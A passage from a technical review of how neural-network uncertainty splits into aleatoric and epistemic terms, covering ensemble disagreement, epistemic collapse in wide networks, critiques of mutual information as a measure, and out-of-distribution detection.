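On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian networks' probabilities were better calibrated on average than a single ordinary network's, but much worse calibrated than a deep ensemble's when the corruption was strong. Disagreement in unfamiliar directions can therefore make predictions worse when the unfamiliar part of an input is irrelevant to its class. To address this, the researchers proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary. This prior made the Bayesian networks' accuracy competitive with that of deep ensembles in many tests, but it also limits how much the networks disagree in those directions.

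An ensemble's members ignore the unconstrained directions only if training penalises large weights. Without a penalty, these weights keep their random starting values, and the members disagree by an amount that depends on how large those values were. Young tested this with linear models that had 60 input variables but only 20 training examples. The variance of an ensemble's predictions closely matched the formula

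α² ‖P x*‖²

where P x* is the part of the new input that lies in directions the training examples don't cover, and α is the scale of the starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the variance, although nobody has learned or forgotten anything. The ensemble's variance matched the exact Bayesian value only when α happened to equal the scale of the prior.

### Epistemic collapse

In epistemic collapse, measured epistemic uncertainty shrinks as models grow, although the lack of knowledge remains. Disagreement among small networks can also fall far below the true epistemic uncertainty. Young built a problem in which the true value is fixed at 0.531 bits. During the experiment, the value measured by ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.333 to 0.0005 bits.

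Larger networks can disagree less than smaller ones, even though they have more ways to fit the same data. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found this with ensembles of ten fully connected networks and with MC dropout. On MNIST, the epistemic term fell as the networks became wider, for any given number of training images. On CIFAR-10, it was low for wide networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to peak. These networks were no less accurate than narrower ones trained on the same images.

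In some of the CIFAR-10 models, the collapse made the average epistemic term lower on unfamiliar house numbers than on CIFAR-10's own test images, and the AUROC fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. This happened with wide networks trained on few images, but also with narrow networks trained on many, which Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Size alone doesn't ruin detection, since wide networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well.

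Kirsch (2024) proposes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that a wide network already works like an ensemble. This would matter because averaging can hide disagreement between models. In the earlier example, two models predicted (1, 0) and two predicted (0, 1), so the total of 1 bit was all epistemic. Suppose we pair each model of the first kind with one of the second and treat each pair's average as a single model. Both pairs then predict (0.5, 0.5). The total is still 1 bit, but because the pairs agree, all of it now counts as aleatoric.

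The epistemic term of a large ensemble is the disagreement between groups of its members plus the average disagreement within each group. As the groups grow, their average predictions become more alike, so the disagreement between them tends to zero. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of up to twelve. On images of house numbers, the epistemic term between groups fell as the groups got larger, and detection of these images as out-of-distribution slowly got worse.

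If the units in a wide layer work like the members of such a group, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members should largely agree. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) proved a related result for simpler models with fixed random features and a trained last layer. If these models have more features than they need to fit the data, an infinite ensemble of them makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model.

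Kirsch also trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at several widths and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs.

| Width | Epistemic term, digits | Epistemic term, clothing | AUROC of the epistemic term | Total uncertainty, clothing minus digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% | 0.482 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% | 0.329 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% | 0.275 |

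The epistemic term fell by about half on clothing and by three quarters on digits from the narrowest networks to the widest, but it separated the two slightly better. A system that ranks inputs by this term would therefore benefit from the wider networks, while one that kept a threshold chosen for the narrow networks would miss more of the clothing.

The last column is harder to explain by implicit ensembling. Averaging probabilities within groups moves uncertainty from the epistemic term to the aleatoric term without changing the total, as in the example with two pairs. But here the difference in total uncertainty between clothing and digits shrank by 43%. The simple version of the explanation doesn't predict this change, which may occur because a network averages internal signals rather than probabilities.

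Kirsch looked for a hidden ensemble in one wide network by searching for ten ways to switch off some of its weights so that each remaining subnetwork still classified the training digits well. The subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. However, the search favored subnetworks that used different weights from one another, so the result shows that a wide network contains subnetworks that disagree, but not that it normally averages over them. Kirsch also cautions that the experiments don't prove the hypothesis.

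Ensemble members can also agree under shift in graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that errors grew under covariate shift, but the members' predictions stayed so similar that averaging them improved the loss by less than 3%.

### How high confidence limits the epistemic term

Christensen and colleagues found another reason why the epistemic term is small in confident models. With only a few models, the term often cannot make up all of a small total, even though the general limits on it would allow this.

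For an ensemble with two classes and a given total uncertainty, the epistemic term is largest when at most one model is unsure. If two models are unsure, we can move a little probability for the first class from the model that gives it less to the model that gives it more. The average prediction doesn't change, so the total stays the same. The sum of the two models' entropies falls because the entropy curve bends downwards, so the epistemic term rises. We can repeat this until at most one model is unsure.

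With four models and a fairly low total, three are then certain of the same class, and the fourth predicts (1 − s, s). This gives

AU = H(1 − s, s) / 4 and TU = H(1 − s/4, s/4)

| s | TU (bits) | Lowest possible AU | Highest possible EU | Highest possible share of EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.117 | 0.051 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.544 | 0.250 | 0.294 | 54% |
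| 1 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | 100% |

With four models, the aleatoric term must be larger than the epistemic term whenever the total is below about 0.49 bits. The limit on the epistemic share rises with more models. At a total of 0.169 bits, it is 30% with four models and 52% with ten. Christensen and colleagues proved the limit for two classes. For more classes, it is a conjecture that agrees with their simulations.

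Christensen and colleagues then trained ensembles and MC dropout models of four sizes, from 4 to 41 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. As the networks grew, both uncertainty terms shrank, and the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest. Accuracy and detection of held-out classes both improved. Larger networks made more confident predictions, and the limit on the epistemic share is tighter for confident predictions. The limit doesn't explain why larger networks were more confident, and the researchers don't consider it the only cause of collapse.

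Adding models to an ensemble raised the epistemic share, partly because a small random sample of networks usually underestimates the disagreement among all the networks that the same training could produce. When the researchers corrected for this bias, the average epistemic term changed little with the number of models, except when there were fewer models than classes.

The epistemic term may also shrink because larger models have less left to learn. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares the loss a better model could still remove with the part of that loss removed by averaging an ensemble. Both fell as the language models grew, but the part removed by the ensemble fell more slowly. Ensembles therefore captured a growing share of what the models didn't know, even as their members disagreed less. These results cover changes in model, data and context size,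 so they don't settle whether the members would disagree enough under distribution shift.

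## Is the decomposition a sound diagnosis?

If a single network's total uncertainty falls while its errors increase, the missing epistemic term may not be the only problem. The drop is in the network's estimate of label noise, which may itself be wrong. Researchers also dispute whether the aleatoric and epistemic terms measure what their names suggest.

### A missing term or a wrong noise estimate

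For the blurred frog, whose label noise is 0.72 bits, the network that outputs (0.98, 0.02) has a total uncertainty of only 0.14 bits. If it had output the correct probabilities, (0.8, 0.2), the better noise estimate alone would have corrected the total, with the epistemic term still at zero.

Defenders of the decomposition can reply that the noise estimate is wrong because the network doesn't know the true probabilities, which is exactly what epistemic uncertainty means. Schweighofer and colleagues build this idea into their definition of total uncertainty, the cross-entropy between the network's prediction p and the true probabilities q:

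CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

They treat the first term as a property of the network that makes the prediction, so it can't be a wrong estimate. The second is the extra uncertainty from using this network in place of the true model. For the frog, the terms are 0.14 and 0.22 bits, which add up to 0.36 bits. This is only half the label noise, even though the missing term is now exactly right.

Swapping p and q gives H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), which is 0.72 + 0.43 = 1.15 bits, the network's average loss on such pictures. By this definition, the network's noise estimate is 0.58 bits too low, and it leaves out 0.43 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues prefer the original order because it suits their applications better, so the diagnosis depends partly on a choice of definition. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with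 Posterior Risk*, note that no definition of the two kinds of uncertainty is universally accepted. They propose another, based on a predictor's expected loss over all the functions that could plausibly be the true one given the data.

Noise estimates also go wrong in networks that predict numbers, where they can rise under shift. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested such networks on images, including images of cells and chairs from outside the range of the training data. They expected only the epistemic variance to rise, but in conventionally trained ensembles and Bayesian networks the aleatoric variance rose too. For the paper's own method, which trains separate networks for the prediction and the noise, the main text reports that both variances rose, but an appendix describes the noise estimate as stable. The true noise in these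 datasets is unknown, so the comparison can't show which estimate was accurate.

Yi and Bessa also show how a model's error gets into its noise estimate. Let b be the difference between the prediction and the true function at some input, and let ε be noise with mean zero and variance s². The expected squared error is then

E[(b + ε)²] = s² + b²

because the cross-term 2bε averages to zero. A network that learns its noise estimate from squared errors therefore counts its own mistakes as noise. If the noise variance is 1 and the prediction is off by 2, the estimate comes out at 5. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) calls this "aleatoric bleed" and warns that uncertainty can leak in both directions.

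In other experiments, the two terms behave as the theory predicts. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on one group of patients and tested on 300 patients from another. For three measures of the disease, the epistemic term was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high in the new group, while the aleatoric term was 0.98 to 1.09 times as high. The paper takes this as confirmation that the decomposition works. But a stable noise estimate can still be wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites an earlier finding that some networks output a constant noise variance outside their training data, and such a network would pass the same test.

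### Which properties should a measure of ignorance have?

Wimmer and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They list properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and check whether mutual information, the usual measure, has them. With two classes, a belief about the model is a distribution over the probability of the first class.

| Property | Does mutual information have it? |
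|---|---|
| It is zero when all belief rests on one value | yes |
| It is largest when every value is equally plausible | no |
| It doesn't fall when belief spreads out around the same mean | yes |
| It doesn't change when belief moves without changing its spread | no |

The coin of unknown bias violates the second property. A uniform distribution over biases is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, but its epistemic term is only 0.28 bits. The term reaches 1 bit when half the models assign probability 1 to heads and the other half assign probability 1 to tails. Someone with that belief knows more, because they have ruled out every bias in between.

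The last property fails with just two models. If one gives the first class a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6, the epistemic term is 0.029 bits. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 1, the gap is the same, but the term is 0.108 bits, almost four times as high.

Wimmer and colleagues also count the third property as violated, but their example doesn't test it, because the property requires a fixed mean and the example changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5. When belief spreads out around a fixed mean, the total stays the same and the average entropy can't rise, because entropy is concave. The epistemic term is the total minus the average entropy, so it can't fall. The total has a related weakness, though, because it doesn't reflect how widely belief is spread around the mean.

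Both real violations make sense if the purpose is to learn which model is right. When one model gives the first class a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 1, a single label from the second class rules out the second model. When they give 0.4 and 0.6, one label only shifts the odds from even to 60:40. Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information for that purpose. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that mutual information captures conflict between models rather than ignorance.

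They also question whether the aleatoric and epistemic terms should add up to the total. Before a learner has seen any flips of a coin, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum, say 1 bit each. The aleatoric term would then have to be zero, even though the coin might be fair, in which case its true noise would be 1 bit. Total minus epistemic uncertainty would therefore be at best a lower bound on the noise. Mutual information avoids this contradiction only because it doesn't reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

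None of this criticism changes the zero for a single network, since the first property requires it.

In experiments, Wimmer and colleagues found that total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly but that its division into aleatoric and epistemic terms was often implausible. With more training data, the aleatoric term fell in three of four cases, although the true noise hadn't changed. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. An ensemble and a Laplace approximation both became more uncertain, but the Laplace approximation put almost the whole increase in the epistemic term, while the ensemble divided it between the two.

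### Other measures of disagreement

One alternative replaces entropy with variance. If a model gives a class the probability p, the variance of a label that is 1 for this class and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p). For several models with average probability p̄, the law of total variance gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops separate measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for each class. Another approach keeps the average entropy as the aleatoric term but measures disagreement by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence across all pairs of models.

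The table shows these measures for the earlier example, in which four models agree on a familiar input and one disagrees with the other three on a shifted input.

| Epistemic measure | Four models, familiar | Four models, shifted | One network, either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.738 | 0 |
| Variance of the class probability | 0 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Divergence between pairs | 0 | 2.44 | 0 |

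All three are zero for one network, because a single prediction has no variance and doesn't diverge from itself. Its total uncertainty also still falls under shift, from 0.09 to 0.01 when measured by variance, while the total for all four networks together rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

Variance has one of the properties that mutual information lacks, because it stays the same when every model's prediction shifts by the same amount. It is 0.01 for two models that give 0.4 and 0.6, and also for two that give 0.8 and 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) states that the variance measure avoids all the violations. But variance isn't largest under complete ignorance either, since it is 0.083 for the coin of unknown bias and 0.25 for two models that are certain of opposite outcomes.

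Grünefeld and colleagues get a positive epistemic term from one trained network by assuming that the weights are equally uncertain in every direction. To a first approximation, the variance of a class probability is then proportional to ‖g‖², where g is the gradient of that probability with respect to the weights. This doesn't contradict the zero in the table, because they assume a posterior with some width instead of one concentrated at a single point.

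However, a positive term does not have to rise under shift. In the model with a logit difference of 2x, the slope is the only weight, and the probability p changes with the slope at the rate p(1 − p)x. The squared rate is 0.011 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, but 0.00005 at x = 3, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Both terms of the decomposition therefore fall, and so does the total.

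### Do the two terms measure different things?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the aleatoric and epistemic terms separate noise from lack of knowledge in practice. They trained twelve kinds of model that give a distribution over predictions, including ensembles, MC dropout and SNGP, on ImageNet. They then measured the rank correlation between the two terms, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. It was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve.

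Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so models learn less about them. Using a related decomposition, the researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a measure of distance between features. The distance measure had an unfair advantage at detecting corrupted images because its training included corruptions of the same strength, and its lead disappeared when the strength changed.

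*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar overlap for photographs of facial expressions. The epistemic term detected corrupted photographs with an AUROC of 59.9%, only slightly better than the aleatoric term's 58.7%. The aleatoric term was also only slightly better at detecting photographs that people disagreed about, with 89.7% against the epistemic term's 86.1%.

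Schweighofer and colleagues found that aleatoric measures were better on average than epistemic ones at telling familiar from unfamiliar data, the reverse of the usual order. Total uncertainty did best on average. They trained ensembles on four image datasets and tested 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, and an epistemic measure did best in only one pair. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the epistemic measures were better at intermediate levels of corruption but had no advantage at the highest.

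Defenders of the decomposition argue that correlation between its two estimates doesn't invalidate it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a theorem that valid aleatoric and epistemic estimates must be highly correlated on data where noise and difficulty occur together. A fairer test is to change the true noise and check whether the epistemic estimate stays the same. The estimates can fail this test too. In one comparison in the paper, the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true noise was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for a model trained from scratch.

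The correlations may also be weaker under distribution shift, where they matter most. Schweighofer and colleagues found strong correlations among many of their measures on familiar CIFAR-10 images but much weaker ones on unfamiliar images. Dividing the total incorrectly between the two terms doesn't change their sum, so it doesn't affect a system that compares an ensemble's total with a threshold. But it may mislead a person who uses the terms to explain why the total changed.

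### Ambiguous questions put to language models

Ambiguity can make uncertainty estimates for language models almost useless. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), cited by Grünefeld and colleagues, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that existing estimators did little better than guessing once the noise in the answers was more than trivial.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes how this can happen. Suppose someone asks who won the election without saying which one, and two elections are equally likely to be meant. The correct uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. But a model may name the winner of the same election every time and give that answer a high probability, so its measured uncertainty is close to zero. Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite problem, because a model that varies its answer looks uncertain even though every answer is right.

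In the election example, the total is low because the noise estimate is bad. Adding models would help only if some of them interpreted the question as being about the other election. *Why Don't You Know?* also found that some models were better at identifying underspecified questions when they stated their confidence in words, so a model may contain information about the ambiguity that its answer probabilities don't reflect.

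These results count against the estimators more than against the definitions. A model that gave half its probability to each winner would have an aleatoric term of 1 bit, which is the correct value, but such a model is hard to get. When Grünefeld and colleagues combined their two terms to predict which answers were correct, the AUROC was only 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with several plausible answers, and near chance on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

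### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young proved that this definition conflicts with measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. The proof uses two kinds of input, A and B. Every training example is of kind A, and its label is a fair coin toss. For kind B, the label is determined by a hidden bit J, which is set by a fair coin toss.

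Before anyone has seen an example of kind B, its label is uncertain by 1 bit. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty, so mutual information counts the whole bit as epistemic. But examples of kind A reveal nothing about J, so no number of them would reduce this uncertainty. By the usual definition, the bit isn't epistemic, although a single labelled example of kind B would remove it.

Young resolves the conflict with three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from another source would remove. Uncertainty under distribution shift often falls in the third category. In practice, the boundary between the two epistemic categories is gradual. If one training example in a thousand is of kind B, the expected epistemic term is 0.999ⁿ bits after n examples, which is 0.90 bits after 100 and 0.37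 bits after 1,000.

New data can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without changing the total. Suppose J and the label are independent coin tosses, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the report, knowing J wouldn't help to predict the label, so the label's 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. After the report, anyone who knew J would also know the label, so the same bit is epistemic.

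Defenders of the decomposition can say that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some possible data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one may collect. In practice, people often use the word more narrowly, to mean reducible by more data of the kind already collected. Some validate an epistemic measure by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and others respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more such data. Mutual information still works as a measure under the broader meaning, since an example of kind B would remove the bit.

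Young's construction also shows that the epistemic term can approach zero while the total stays correct. If a network trains on many versions of the problem, with J set at random each time, the best prediction for kind B is an even split. Every member of an ensemble converges on it, so the measured epistemic term tends to zero. This is how the ensembles in Young's experiment lost almost all their disagreement. But an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the correct total. A single network that makes this prediction also has the right total, although all of it appears as label noise.

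### Doubt about where a model applies

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, divide epistemic uncertainty by its source. Training can end at different solutions, the training set is only one sample, and the model may be unable to represent the true function. They add a separate category for doubt about the model's domain of validity, that is, whether the model still applies to new data. They measure this doubt by a distance d(p, p̃) between the label probabilities in the training domain, p, and those in the new domain, p̃.

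Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and a pattern that meant disease in 99% of the old images means disease in only 60% of the new ones. After training on a million old images, every member of an ensemble can predict 99%. Their agreement is well founded for the old scanner, but it is not evidence about the new one. Haußmann and colleagues warn that whether an uncertainty estimate rises in such a case depends on the method, because most methods assume that training and test data come from the same source.

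Their distance, d(p, p̃), is zero under covariate shift, because the label probabilities for each input stay the same by definition. It would therefore assign no uncertainty to the picture of the dog in the raincoat, although the network has never seen such a picture. Haußmann and colleagues do describe the category more broadly, as applying a model outside the range that its training data cover. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) also gives shift its own term in a bound on epistemic error, alongside separate terms for scarce data and for a restricted model.

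Defenders can accept the new category and keep the decomposition, because doubt about validity is still a lack of knowledge. A posterior could represent this doubt by including models in which the new scanner behaves differently. This is difficult in practice because someone has to think of those models and assign them prior probabilities, which can't be determined from the old images.

### Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity of the input

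Li and colleagues object to using any of these terms to detect unfamiliar inputs, because uncertainty about which known class is correct is different from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. A network trained on cats and dogs can classify an airplane as a dog with high confidence if the airplane has the features the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

Unfamiliarity depends on quantities that class probabilities don't include. Suppose one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, and a certain picture is 50 times as likely to occur among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is unfamiliar is

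(0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) = 0.34

The calculation is the same whether the classifier is certain that the picture shows a dog or gives cat and dog even odds.

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods don't remove this mismatch. If every member of an ensemble relies on the same features, they can all classify the airplane as a dog. Measuring the distance between features doesn't fully solve the problem either. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet photographs from those of unfamiliar images, which a real detector can't do because it doesn't have unfamiliar examples in advance. On difficult datasets, even this classifier couldn't separate them fully. Keeping only the most useful directions among the features raised the AUROC of a distance measure by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best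 for one kind of unfamiliar image made others harder to detect.

Defenders have a good reply when known classes appear in an unfamiliar form. If a network recognises a dog in a raincoat, nobody needs to check the picture, and total uncertainty can help to find the pictures it gets wrong. When Schweighofer and colleagues used an ensemble's average prediction on familiar test images, measures of total uncertainty were the best at finding its mistakes. Total uncertainty also did well in their tests on unfamiliar datasets, so whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the network gets it wrong often have similar answers in practice.

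The reply is weaker for the fox. If 95% of the cats and dogs that look like this fox are cats, a network that outputs 95% cat and 5% dog would be right about the choice between cat and dog, and its low entropy would be accurate for that choice. To detect the fox, a system also needs the probability that the answer is neither, and splitting the entropy over cat and dog into two terms can't provide it.
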